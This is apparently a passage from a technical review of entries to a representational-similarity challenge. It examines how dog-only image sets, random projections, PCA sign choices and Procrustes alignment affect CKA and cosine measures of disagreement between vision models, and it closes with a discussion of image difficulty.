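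### Searching 6,250 photographs

The team took all 6,250 ImageNet validation photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven wild canids, 50 of each, as candidates. It ran them through 25 *proxy models*, which stood in for the full pool during the search. The proxies came from all the major architecture families and took images at several resolutions.

The team scored each photograph by how much the proxies diverged on it and kept the top 5,000. It started the set with the 200 highest-scoring photographs, then repeatedly added whichever one most reduced the proxies' average CKA, until the set had 1,000. This *greedy* search can miss good combinations because it never reconsiders an earlier choice.

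The next stage, *simulated annealing*, corrects for this by randomly swapping photographs in and out of the set. It accepts every swap that lowers CKA and some that raise it, though fewer of these as the search goes on. Accepting swaps that raise CKA helps the search escape from sets that no single swap can improve. The team planned three runs of 200,000 steps each, but other jobs on its computing cluster kept interrupting them. The winning set came from the first completed run, followed by a final round that accepted only swaps that lowered CKA.

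### How much of the divergence carried over to other models

An earlier version of the entry used 11 proxies, all of which took images at 224 by 224 pixels. Both versions scored lower in the official evaluation than on their own proxies, but by very different amounts.

| Proxy models | Average CKA on proxies | Score on proxies | Official score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, one resolution | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.547 | 0.037 |
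| 25, several resolutions | 0.441 | 0.559 | 0.554 | 0.005 |

The first set scored better on its own proxies but worse in the official evaluation. We would expect this if part of its divergence was a selection artefact, with the search exploiting quirks of its 11 proxies that the rest of the pool did not share. With 25 proxies, a photograph that affected only one of them would have changed the average less, so the search had to find photographs on which more of them disagreed.

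The small drop for the second set is good evidence that its divergence extends beyond the proxies. Even if all 25 proxies were in the official pool of 141 models, only 300 of the 9,870 pairs would consist of two proxies, and 6,670, or 68 per cent, would contain none. The official score therefore depends mainly on models that the team did not use in its search. But the team chose the proxies to cover every major family, so most of the other models were probably closely related to at least one of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the photographs would make a new kind of model disagree with the others.

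The reason the drop shrank is less clear. The second version had more proxies and a wider range of resolutions, and its search stopped early, which left less opportunity to exploit quirks. The drop also depends on which models the team picked as proxies. If the 11 proxies were less alike than the pool as a whole, their score would have been higher than the official one on any set of images, even a random one. The team could have checked this by comparing the proxies' average CKA with the pool's on random dog photographs.

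### The 125 categories that remain

*Dogs aren't Cars*, in which the same team later presented its argument, claims that restricting the images to dog breeds removes the categorical signal "entirely". The algebra supports this only if all the images come from a single category, but the candidate images came from 125. ImageNet treats beagles and basset hounds as different classes, and a network trained on ImageNet learns to tell them apart. The breeds' average embeddings therefore differ, so *M* doesn't vanish after centring.

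The restriction probably makes *M* much smaller, because breeds of dog have more in common than dogs and fire engines. But models could still agree in placing terriers near other terriers, or wolves nearer to huskies than to pugs. If the category part kept a weight of 0.5 in the earlier calculation, CKA would be (0.5 + 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.6 instead of 0.4. The winning set's average CKA was 0.446, so the models' representations still had a good deal in common, and some of that may have come from separating the breeds in similar ways.

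We could directly measure how much of the remaining agreement comes from breed. One way is to subtract each breed's average from its embeddings and recalculate CKA on the deviations. Another is to use many photographs of a single breed, though ImageNet's validation set has only 50 of each. If the score barely changed in either test, breed would account for little of the agreement.

### No score for random dogs

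The winning set differs from an ordinary sample of ImageNet in two ways. It contains only dogs and other canids, and a search picked the photographs to lower CKA. The team attributes the set's success mainly to its being all canids, but reports no score for 1,000 dog photographs drawn at random, so the search's effect is unclear. If random dog photographs scored 0.54, the search contributed almost nothing, but if they scored 0.45, the set would owe far more to the search than the team's explanation implies.

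The missing comparison matters more because the other image entry scored nearly as well without limiting its photographs to one kind of object. Its best set, with 700 photographs from ObjectNet and 300 from ImageNet, scored 0.5447, only 0.0097 below the dogs. The entry judged photographs one at a time by the cosine between models' embeddings, and also tried to avoid choosing photographs that caused the same disagreement. However, ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints and backgrounds may have lowered CKA for other reasons.

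Four image sets would separate the two effects, each with 1,000 photographs and scored on the same models:

| | Chosen at random | Chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed categories | baseline | effect of the search alone |
| Dogs and wild canids | effect of the restriction alone | winning entry, 0.554 |

The random dogs are the baseline for the winning entry, and ideally they would include the same number of each breed. The search could have chosen, for example, 40 pugs and no beagles, and part of its advantage over random dogs would then come from its mix of breeds.

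A search for low CKA can also lower the score by selecting a few photographs with extreme embeddings, like the photograph of the sky in the example of model D and its copy. Averaging over 25 proxies makes this less likely, because a photograph must be extreme in several models, and in different ways, to lower many of the scores. Rescoring the set without the photographs that have the largest embeddings would test whether this happened.

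### Texture, shape and scene

The team also proposes that the models disagree because convolutional networks arrange dog photographs by local texture and background, vision transformers by pose and silhouette, and models trained on images and text by the meaning of the scene. This is plausible, but the team inferred it from other studies. It did not test whether dogs in similar poses lie close together in the transformers, or whether the same is true of dogs on grass in the convolutional networks.

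The claim about texture comes from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who gave the shape of one object the texture of another. Convolutional networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people named the one that supplied the shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiment favoured this result. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, and it often contained recognisable pieces of the outline of the object it came from. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them think about shape.

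Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid mainly disrupts an object's overall shape, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts. They tested networks and 20 people on photographs from 16 broad categories.

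| | Texture removed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

The percentages are shares of each system's accuracy on the original photographs, and the dashes mark comparisons that matter less here. The basic ResNet50 relied mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a muzzle, and much less on texture. Modern training raised its accuracy on the finely shuffled photographs from 28 to 62 per cent without any change in architecture. A difference in how models process dog photographs could therefore come from their training as easily as from their design.

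These experiments measure classification, not geometry, so they don't rule out the team's explanation. A network could arrange dogs by fur texture without needing that texture to recognise a dog. But the explanation needs its own evidence, which could come from smoothing the texture in the 1,000 dog photographs or replacing their backgrounds with plain grey. If CKA between convolutional networks and transformers then rose more than it did for a matched random set of dogs, the removed feature would be a likely source of the disagreement.

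Evidence that architecture is the main source of differences between models is also mixed. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026), by Sirikova and Chan, found that convolutional networks and transformers formed separate groups under both CKA and Procrustes distance, even on images unlike their training data. Ciernik and colleagues studied a larger and more varied set of models and found clear clusters by training objective but none by architecture. The two results are compatible if the two studies' models vary in different ways. The dog set could produce similar groups, but a single average over 9,870 pairs can't show which models belong to which group.

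### Which score is the misleading one

*Dogs aren't Cars* argues that the high score on mixed categories is the misleading one, rather than the low score on dogs alone, which might seem rigged because the other categories were removed. According to the paper, CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and on a varied set it mostly measures agreement about categories. Any two competent classifiers will agree that dogs aren't cars, so a high score reveals little about whether they represent a particular dog in the same way.

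The earlier calculation supports this. With a category weight of 3, halving the agreement within categories lowers CKA only from 0.85 to 0.80, a change few people would notice in a table of scores. A CKA of 0.80 therefore does not show that two models represent individual photographs similarly.

Jones and colleagues had already reached a related conclusion in a different way in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), where they argue that features which often occur together in the same image inflate similarity scores. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, explains the problem with two imaginary networks. One has a unit that detects cats' ears, and the other a unit that detects cats' tails. Most photographs with cats' ears also contain a tail, so the two units respond to nearly the same photographs and CKA is high, even though the units detect different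 things.

To separate such features, Jones and colleagues change the pixels of a photograph of, say, a toucan until one network gives it the same embedding as a photograph of a cat. If that network only detects tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears. A second network that detects ears doesn't respond to it, so the apparent similarity between the two networks disappears. Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary validation photographs and much lower on images made this way.

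Photographs of a single category break part of the same link more simply. If every photograph shows a cat with both ears and a tail, both detectors are always on, and centring removes them, leaving only each network's response to differences between cats. The two methods also have different weaknesses. The altered images are strange, and each is built to suit one network, so some of the disagreement may come from the other network's response to pictures unlike anything in its training. The dog photographs are real, but they cover a small part of what the models have learned.

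*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) identifies another source of inflated scores, which the restriction to dogs doesn't remove. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar embeddings in the first few layers of any network, including networks with random weights. Two photographs of white dogs on snow could therefore have similar embeddings in every model in the pool, whatever the models had learned about dogs.

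Still, there are good reasons not to treat the single-category score as the true one. The distances between categories are as much a part of a model's representational geometry as the distances within them. A model that places wolves near dogs and far from cars has learned something that another model might not have, and photographs of dogs alone can't reveal that difference. Models may also differ within a category in ways that neither uses. For example, two models might represent the lighting in photographs of beagles differently simply because organising the photographs by lighting was of no use to either.

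Ciernik and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea that mixed sets mainly measure competence. For each dataset, they compared the CKA of two models with the difference in their accuracy. On ImageNet, the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. If shared competence determined the score, those pairs should have scored high. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, the relation was strong, and they found no pairs that were both accurate and dissimilar.

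This is almost the opposite of what the dog entry would lead us to expect. It suggests that limiting images to one domain doesn't always make good models disagree, perhaps because distinguishing similar flowers requires particular features that all successful models must find. The comparison isn't exact, since the flower photographs came from a standard dataset and no one had searched them for disagreement. That difference is another reason to score randomly chosen dog photographs, because if their results resemble those for the flowers, the search for disagreement matters more than the restriction to one domain.

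Scores on a mixed set of images can be used to test whether models organise the world into similar categories, while scores on a single-category set can be used to test whether they organise the members of that category in the same way. The dog entry is a strong argument that researchers often report the first kind of score and interpret it as the second. It doesn't show that the disagreement within categories is deeper or more genuine than the agreement between them.

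### Choosing models instead of images

The model track reversed the task. Entrants chose 20 of the 141 models, and the organisers calculated the chosen models' average CKA on images the entrants had not seen. The team behind the dog photographs won this track too, with a score of 0.7587, compared with 0.7508 for the best set from any other entrant and 0.5557 for a baseline. Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* describes calculating CKA for every pair of models on its own set of 5,000 images and searching for the group with the highest average.

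The team had expected vision transformers to win because self-attention produces uniform representations across a network's layers. *The Triangle of Similarity* had also found that transformers were more tightly grouped than convolutional networks. But in the team's two preliminary tests, an all-transformer set scored 0.49 and 0.39, while the winning set scored 0.68 and 0.65. The winning set consisted mostly of small convolutional networks, including several designed for mobile phones. The team's explanation is that small networks have too little capacity to develop idiosyncrasies and so end up with similar solutions.

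The calculation with categories suggests that a small network may keep the differences between categories but lose much of the detail within them. If the category part had a weight of 9 instead of 3, CKA would rise from 0.85 to 0.94 even though the models agreed no better about individual images. This fits the argument in *Dogs aren't Cars* that small models fall back on what any competent classifier must represent. But the models would then score higher because they had less detail on which they could differ, not because they had converged on the same way of representing a photograph.

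It is also uncertain whether capacity is the cause. Earlier research, summarised by Ciernik and colleagues, found that copies of a network trained from different starting weights become more similar as the network gets wider, whereas the team's explanation would predict the opposite. The winning set also includes VGG-11, an old convolutional network with about 133 million parameters, far more than many transformers have. To isolate the effect of capacity, researchers would need to compare small and large versions of the same architectures with the same training.

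Another entry shows that a poor choice of images can badly mislead a search for similar models. *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* tests four sets of models on 500 images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with only ten easily distinguished categories, and on 500 from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

| Set of models | CKA on Imagenette | CKA on CIFAR-100 | Official score |
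|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed architectures, optimised on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Attention-based, optimised on both | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Transformers, chosen by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Related convolutional networks and hybrids | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The set that scored highest on Imagenette had the lowest official score. The team attributes this to Imagenette's ten categories, since convolutional networks and transformers can agree on a few obvious distinctions and still disagree on finer ones. The very high category weight hides the disagreement within categories, which is the reverse of the composition effect in the dog photographs.

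Selection probably contributed as well. The two sets that the team optimised using Imagenette lost 0.28 and 0.26 in the official evaluation, while the transformers it chose by hand lost only 0.06. If the ten categories had inflated every set's score equally, the losses should have been similar. This pattern is what we would expect if the search had found models that looked alike on those 500 images in particular, but four sets can't rule out that transformers respond differently to Imagenette for some other reason.

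An official score can also be higher than a preliminary one. The winning set of small networks scored 0.65 on the team's own images and 0.76 on the organisers' images, which the team suggests may have been less noisy. In the model track, the images changed between the two scores and the models stayed the same, whereas the dog entry was meant to keep its images and be scored against a larger pool of models. The close match between the dog entry's two scores, 0.559 and 0.554, is therefore evidence that its photographs make other models disagree too, but it doesn't show that those models would disagree as much on other photographs of dogs.

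## Comparing one image across models before and after their axes are aligned

The team that chose dog photographs searched for a set of images with a low CKA. Two other teams in the image track scored each photograph separately. They calculated the cosine between different models' embeddings of it and treated a low cosine as disagreement. Neither team aligned the models' axes first, so both scores could be affected by the coordinate artefact that gave models A and B a cosine of 0 for every photograph despite their identical geometry.

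### A separate random projection for each model

A cosine can only be computed between two lists of equal length, but the models' layers differ in width. Re-Align's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE)* therefore multiplied each embedding by a table of random numbers to produce a list of 256 numbers. This *random projection* roughly preserves the distances between images within one model. But each model had its own table, so the fifth number in one model's list has no particular connection to the fifth number in another's.

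Suppose two models are exact copies and give a photograph the same embedding *h*, scaled to length 1. We project it with two independent tables, *P* and *R*, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/256. The cosine between the results is then approximately

$$\cos(Ph,Rh)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{256}(Ph)_k\,(Rh)_k$$

Each of the 256 products has mean 0 and variance 1/256², so their sum, the cosine, has mean 0 and variance 1/256, or a standard deviation of 1/16. About 95 per cent of such cosines lie between −1/8 and 1/8, even though the models are the same. Two unrelated models would give the same spread, because the calculation does not depend on the two embeddings being equal.

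The SSDE team averaged 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of models. For a single pair, this distance can reach 2, when the embeddings point in opposite directions, but the embeddings of many models can't all point in opposite directions to one another. If *N* embeddings have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine of *c*, the squared length of their sum is *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*c*. This can't be negative, so *c* is at least −1/(*N* − 1), and with 141 models the average distance can't exceed about 1.007. Random tables alone produce an average distance of 1, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0006 because the chance differences between pairs mostly cancel. Nearly every photograph would therefore score close to the maximum possible disagreement, whatever the models had learned.

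The score still ranks the photographs, but the ranking depends on tiny differences produced by one draw of random numbers. The team could have tested this by drawing new tables and ranking the photographs again. If the top 1,000 were mostly different, the original ranking would reveal little about the photographs. The other half of the score, which rewards photographs whose embeddings point in many different directions across the models, has the same problem because it uses the same inner products between models.

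The team defended the cosine by arguing that comparisons should reflect geometry rather than raw coordinates. The principle is good, but a cosine between two models' embeddings satisfies it only if the models share the same axes.

### Four runs with the same disagreement score

The team reported official scores for four sets of 1,000 images:

| Run | How the team chose the images | Official score |
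|---|---|---|
| 1 | The highest disagreement scores | 0.4782 |
| 2 | As run 1, with a penalty for resembling images already chosen | 0.5099 |
| 3 | As run 2, with a learned embedding to measure resemblance and a slightly larger penalty | 0.5409 |
| 4 | As run 3, with a larger penalty and a quota of 700 ObjectNet and 300 ImageNet images | 0.5447 |

The penalty in run 2 compares the images' *signatures*. A signature lists the inner products between every pair of models' projected embeddings of one image, along with a few summary numbers. In run 3, the team trained a small network to turn each signature into 128 numbers. The training pulled two slightly corrupted copies of the same signature together and pushed the signatures of different images apart, most strongly when they were most alike. The team suggests that this helped distinguish images that provoke different kinds of disagreement from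 near-duplicates.

The disagreement score was the same in all four runs, so it can't explain the rise from 0.4782 to 0.5447. The diversity penalty is a more likely cause, and it has a sounder basis than the disagreement score. Each number in a signature depends on the random tables, but the tables are the same for every image, so two nearly identical photographs have nearly identical signatures and the penalty can detect the similarity. Removing one of them would probably lower CKA in any set, because all competent models place near-duplicates close together.

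The cosine score might still explain why run 1 reached 0.4782, but the team reported no score for random images. If 1,000 random images from the same mix of collections scored 0.47, choosing by cosine would have contributed almost nothing. A useful control for the later runs would replace every disagreement score with a random number and keep the rest of the procedure the same. If this also scored about 0.54, the diversity penalty would explain the result.

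Run 4 is hard to interpret even without this problem, because the team raised the penalty and added the quota at the same time. The gain was only 0.0038, and the team left other submissions with similar scores out of its table. ObjectNet images may well divide models more than ImageNet images do. Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* takes all 1,000 of its images from ObjectNet, on the theory that odd viewpoints and backgrounds remove familiar textures. But it reports no score for them, so it doesn't supply the missing baseline either.

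### Principal components with arbitrary signs

*Maximally Disagreeing Images* (2026) replaced random projection with principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each embedding by its positions along the cloud's principal components. The study chose 20 very dissimilar models, with an average CKA of 0.087, and ran PCA on each separately. It kept the first 16, 32 or 64 components and calculated cosines between the models' shortened embeddings. It gave more weight to pairs of models with a higher CKA, on the reasoning that disagreement between similar models was more likely to come from something ambiguous in the image.

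PCA axes are less arbitrary than random ones because they follow the directions in which a model's embeddings vary most. But the sign of each axis is arbitrary, so it can point either way. *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) illustrates this with a well-known set of flower measurements, which can be plotted along its first two components in four equally correct ways. With 16 components, there are 65,536 combinations of signs.

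Software has to pick one combination of signs. According to *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026), Stata makes the sum of a component's entries positive, Matlab makes its largest entry positive, and a standard function in R makes its first entry nonnegative. These rules don't help compare two vision models, because they depend on each model's own units, and one model's units have no natural match in the other.

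The order of the components causes a second problem. In model A, the difference between dogs and cars is larger than the difference between day and night, so it becomes the first component. In model C, which multiplies the day-and-night unit by four, the day-and-night difference comes first. A cosine between their PCA coordinates therefore matches A's dog-and-car coordinate with C's day-and-night coordinate. The table gives the cosines for two equally valid choices of sign, and for the best rotation of C onto A.

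| Photograph | PCA axes | PCA axes, C's first component reversed | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog by day | 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dog by night | −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Car by day | −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Car by night | 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

With the first choice of signs, the models seem to agree perfectly about the dog by day and disagree completely about the dog by night. Reversing one axis turns agreement into disagreement for two of the photographs and does the opposite for the other two. After the best rotation, every photograph scores 0.8 because the models weight lighting differently, which affects all four equally.

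### Why different numbers of components ranked the images differently

The PCA team compared its image rankings from 16, 32 and 64 components. The rank correlation was about 0.15 between 16 and 64 components and close to 0 for the other two pairs. The team concluded that the three sizes gave "complementary signals", each capturing a different aspect of disagreement, and averaged each image's ranks across them.

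Unstable axes are another possible explanation, though this is an inference from how PCA works and the team did not test it. The first 16 components should be the same directions whether the program keeps 16 or 32. Suppose components 1 to 16 and components 17 to 32 each contribute half of an embedding's squared length, and the cosines calculated from the two halves vary independently and by the same amount. The cosine from all 32 is then the average of the two, and its correlation with the cosine from the first 16 is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The first 16 usually contribute more than half, because the components are ordered by variance, so the expected correlation is higher still. The added components would have to be very unusual to bring it down to 0.

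Changes of sign could easily do so. The team ran a randomised version of PCA separately for each size, so a component could have pointed in opposite directions in different runs. If signs changed at random in every model, the expected correlation between the rankings would be about 0. The highest correlation was between 16 and 64 components, which also fits this explanation. If the rankings reflected real aspects of disagreement that changed gradually as components were added, we would expect neighbouring sizes to be more alike, especially 32 and 64, which share 32 components.

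*Ensemble Principal Component Analysis* (2023) notes that components can rotate and swap places, as well as change sign, when the analysis uses different subsamples of the data. It deals with the sign problem by storing each component with its mirror image. Repeating the ranking at one size with a new random seed would help decide between the two explanations. If the 16-component ranking did not correlate with its own repeat, averaging it with two others would mostly combine noise.

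The average disagreement was about 0.5 at every size, but what this means depends on how the team scaled the weights for pairs of models. If the weights add up to 1 with each pair counted once, the average cosine was also about 0.5, which suggests that the axes had something in common. If they add up to 1 with each pair counted twice, the average cosine was about 0, as we would expect from unrelated axes. *Maximally Disagreeing Images* also reports no official score, so we can't tell how well the chosen images divided the challenge's models.

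### Rotating every model onto a common average

We can avoid coordinate artefacts by first comparing an image with other images inside each model. *Pointwise Normalised Kernel Alignment*, a method by Kolling and colleagues, takes the image's row in each model's Gram matrix, which lists its similarities to the images in the set, and compares the rows between two models. For the dog by day, models A and B both have the row 5, 3, −3, −5, so they agree perfectly. But the row depends on which other images are in the set, and the method handles only two models at a time.

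Saha and colleagues instead rotate the models themselves until their axes match. They first add columns of zeros to the narrower models so that all the embeddings are equally long. They then average the models' matrices to make a template *M*, and find the rotation or reflection that brings each model closest to it:

$$T_i=\arg\min_{Q}\lVert X_iQ-M\rVert_F,\qquad M\leftarrow\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_iT_i$$

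The left-hand step is the Procrustes alignment used to define Procrustes distance. The right-hand step replaces the template with the average of the rotated models. The program repeats both steps until the template hardly changes. The final template is the *barycentre*, or centre of mass, of the models' clouds, although the procedure may stop at a good solution rather than the best one.

Aligning models A and B takes only one round. Their average is a smaller copy of the same cloud, halfway between the two at 45 degrees. Turning A forward by 45 degrees and B back by 45 degrees makes them coincide, which raises the cosine for every photograph from 0 to 1.

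The rotations then stay fixed. To score a new image, Saha and colleagues apply each model's rotation to its embedding of that image and average the cosines over all pairs of models:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\cos\!\left(y_pT_p,\;y_qT_q\right)$$

where *y*ₚ is model *p*'s embedding of image *x*. This is the same kind of score that the SSDE and PCA teams used, except that its cosines compare matching axes.

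Testing on new images is essential because rotations are flexible, with nearly 500,000 adjustable numbers in 1,000 dimensions. If there were fewer images than dimensions, and all the embeddings were equally long and at right angles to one another, a rotation could match any two models perfectly. Saha and colleagues therefore learned the rotations from 45,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs and kept the other 5,000 for testing.

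To test the alignment, they took a held-out photograph's embedding in one model and looked for its nearest neighbour among the 5,000 embeddings in another. If the alignment works, that neighbour should be the embedding of the same photograph. Guessing would succeed 0.02 per cent of the time. They also measured how well the models' values correlated along each shared axis. The table gives the range across the models in each group.

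| Models aligned together | Same photograph is nearest | Average correlation along the axes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 supervised models of several designs | 64–87% | 0.35–0.53 |
| 5 ResNets | 99–100% | 0.68–0.73 |
| 4 supervised vision transformers | 72–91% | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5 self-supervised models | 96–99% | 0.53–0.64 |

These results are hard to reconcile with separate random projections, which would give near-maximal disagreement for almost every image. A single rotation per model, learned from other photographs, recovered most of the matches. The correlations are much lower than the success rates because a photograph only has to be closer to itself than to 4,999 others to count as a match, so its representations can still differ considerably between models.

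Saha and colleagues found that small or uniform groups aligned best. The four supervised transformers are an exception, since they aligned less well than the self-supervised group, which includes both convolutional networks and transformers. This agrees with Ciernik and colleagues' finding that training objective matters more than architecture, although the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

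### Whether the aligned scores belong to the images

An image's score could still depend on which models are in the group. To test this, Saha and colleagues calculated the scores separately for different groups and correlated them. The correlations were high between convolutional networks and transformers, between supervised and self-supervised models, and between large and small ones.

The comparison between convolutional networks and transformers is especially useful because the two groups had no models in common. It works like a test on held-out models, which a selection artefact would be unlikely to pass. It also complicates the search for images that separate one family from another, because a photograph with a low score usually divides the models within each family too.

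Saha and colleagues then repeated the procedure with untrained, randomly weighted networks, whose scores were largely uncorrelated with those of the trained networks. This suggests that the pixels and the networks' designs aren't enough to produce the agreement between trained groups. The agreement could still come from shared training data, since most of the trained models learned from ImageNet.

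The alignment is limited by the images used to learn it. When Saha and colleagues learned the rotations without any photographs of birds, the scores for birds had little relation to those they got with birds included. The same happened when they left out all animals. Learning from birds alone gave nearly the same scores for birds as learning from every category. An image can therefore score low because the rotations were learned without its category, even if the models agree about that category as much as they do about others.

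This is a particular concern for synthetic images, which can be very unlike the images used to learn the rotations. Ordinary photographs from a new source may be safer. Saha and colleagues applied the ImageNet rotations to THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The groups of models that gave similar scores on ImageNet also did so on THINGS, and the tables of correlations between groups for the two datasets correlated at about 0.99. However, this result describes the overall pattern, so it doesn't show that every unfamiliar object received a reliable score.

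For a given gap between two models' embeddings, the cosine also depends on how far the image lies from the origin, and rotation can't remove this effect. Suppose two aligned models place one image at (5, 0.3) and (5, −0.3), and another at (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3). The gap is 0.6 in both cases, but the cosine is 0.99 for the first image and 0.47 for the second. Images near the origin can therefore seem more divisive than images far from it. Reporting the distance between the aligned embeddings alongside the cosine would show whether this had happened.

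### When the axes themselves carry information

Aligning models by rotation assumes that their original axes don't matter. Kornblith and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that training is equally likely to produce a rotated solution. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, object that many networks process each unit separately. For example, a common step called *ReLU* replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive values unchanged, so its effect depends on the axes.

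In model A, for example, ReLU turns the embeddings (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) into (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so all four photographs remain distinct. If we rotate the embeddings by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, both cars end up at (0, 0), and no later layer can tell the car by day from the car by night. The original and rotated embeddings have the same geometry before ReLU but different geometries after it.

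Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether real networks favour particular axes. This method pairs each unit in one network with the units in another that respond most similarly. They gradually rotated one network's axes and measured how well its units still matched. The match became steadily worse in both early and late layers, whereas rotation should have made no difference on average if the original axes were arbitrary. This held for networks with different starting weights, for a ResNet compared with a VGG network, and for networks trained on different image collections. The rotation would not have changed CKA or Procrustes distance.

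Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report similarly consistent axes, which they call *privileged*, between people's brains, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks. They also found that these axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring.

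Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether privileged axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 images while using soft matching to push one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But soft matching is sensitive to geometry as well as axes, so pushing a network away from the reference may also have worsened its geometry. A stricter test would change the axes while keeping CKA with the reference constant.

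In theory, the two kinds of comparison may sometimes agree. Yamins and Nayebi prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if a linear mapping perfectly matches two networks at two adjacent layers, the individual units that the task relies on must match as well. With ReLU, each such unit leaves a kink in the next layer's response where the unit's value crosses 0, and a linear mapping can't remove it. Compact networks on hard tasks need nearly all their units, so for them it would matter little whether a researcher matched units or rotated whole clouds. But the vision models in the challenge are far from matching perfectly, so the choice can still affect their scores.

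Saha and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring rotation is an assumption, and their framework also allows an alignment that only reorders units. For models A and B, the best reordering swaps B's two units and gives a cosine of 0.6 for every photograph, compared with 1 after rotation. The score is lower because one of B's units responds in the opposite direction to its partner in A. This real difference matters if we want to know whether individual units have the same function, but not if we only want to know whether the models separate the same photographs.

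Even if models have privileged axes, with individual units that carry meaning, the cosine scores of the SSDE and PCA teams don't compare those units. A random projection mixes all of a model's units together, and PCA replaces them with directions of greatest variance. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two models' units respond differently to a photograph.

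## Whether divergent images are simply hard images

Saha and colleagues found that photographs on which convolutional networks disagree tend to make transformers disagree too, possibly because the photographs are simply hard. A blurred or cluttered picture could confuse any model. If so, researchers would learn more about the photographs than about the models from a divergent set, and could build one by collecting bad pictures.

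Entrants in the Re-Align image track differed on whether divergent images are simply hard ones. *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings* calls its disagreement score "hardness", although the team's stated aim was to find more than images that are difficult to classify. *Maximally Disagreeing Images* suggests that disagreement between otherwise similar models reflects ambiguity in the image. Neither team tested the connection between disagreement and difficulty.

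### Four measures of difficulty

Researchers measure how hard an image is in at least four ways. *Classification error* is the share of models that give the wrong label. *Label agreement* is the share of pairs of models that give the same label, whether or not it is right. *Typicality* is how close an image's embedding is to the average embedding of its category. Human measures include how easily people recognise the object and how consistently they name it.

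The first two can conflict, as the possible answers of ten models to one photograph show:

| Answers | Share of models wrong | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 0% | 1 |
| All ten give the same wrong label | 100% | 1 |
| Five correct, five give the same wrong label | 50% | 0.44 |
| Ten different wrong labels | 100% | 0 |

A photograph that every model gets wrong can therefore have perfect label agreement or none. Typicality has a different problem. It is calculated from a model's embeddings, so it depends on the model's geometry. Only the human measures are fully independent of the models.

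### Photographs that every model gets right or wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared how networks trained under 13 conditions classified the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Most were versions of ResNet-18 that differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data or other settings. All 13 networks classified 48.2 per cent of the photographs correctly, and all 13 misclassified another 14.3 per cent. Some networks classified the remaining 37.5 per cent correctly and others did not.

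The networks were about 69 per cent accurate on average. If every photograph had been equally hard and the networks had made independent errors, all 13 would have been right on less than 1 per cent of the photographs. In fact, most photographs are either trivial or impossible for the whole group, a pattern Meding and colleagues call *dichotomous data difficulty*. They found it again in 11 very different models, including transformers, a self-supervised network and one trained on captions. Allowing for one exception among the 11, 46.0 per cent of the photographs were trivial and 11.5 per cent were impossible.

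This helps to explain why ordinary photographs make models look alike. To measure the similarity, Meding and colleagues used *error consistency*, which corrects for the matches that two models would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*_obs is the share of photographs that both models get right or both get wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. The score is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same photographs and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as chance would predict. It was about 0.7 for the ResNet-18 variants. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible photographs, the score fell sharply, to nearly 0 for many pairs of models.

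Removing the photographs on which all the models agreed made much of this drop inevitable. Two models that are each 69 per cent accurate would match on 57 per cent of photographs by chance, so an error consistency of 0.7 means that they match on about 87 per cent. They match on all of the trivial and impossible photographs, which make up 62.5 per cent of the total, so they match on only about 66 per cent of the rest. Chance would give 51 per cent there, so error consistency falls to about 0.3 without any change in the models. Meding and colleagues correctly point out that any one pair of models could still have agreed on the remaining photographs. But they decided which photographs to remove using the same networks whose consistency they measured, so the size of the drop is partly a selection artefact.

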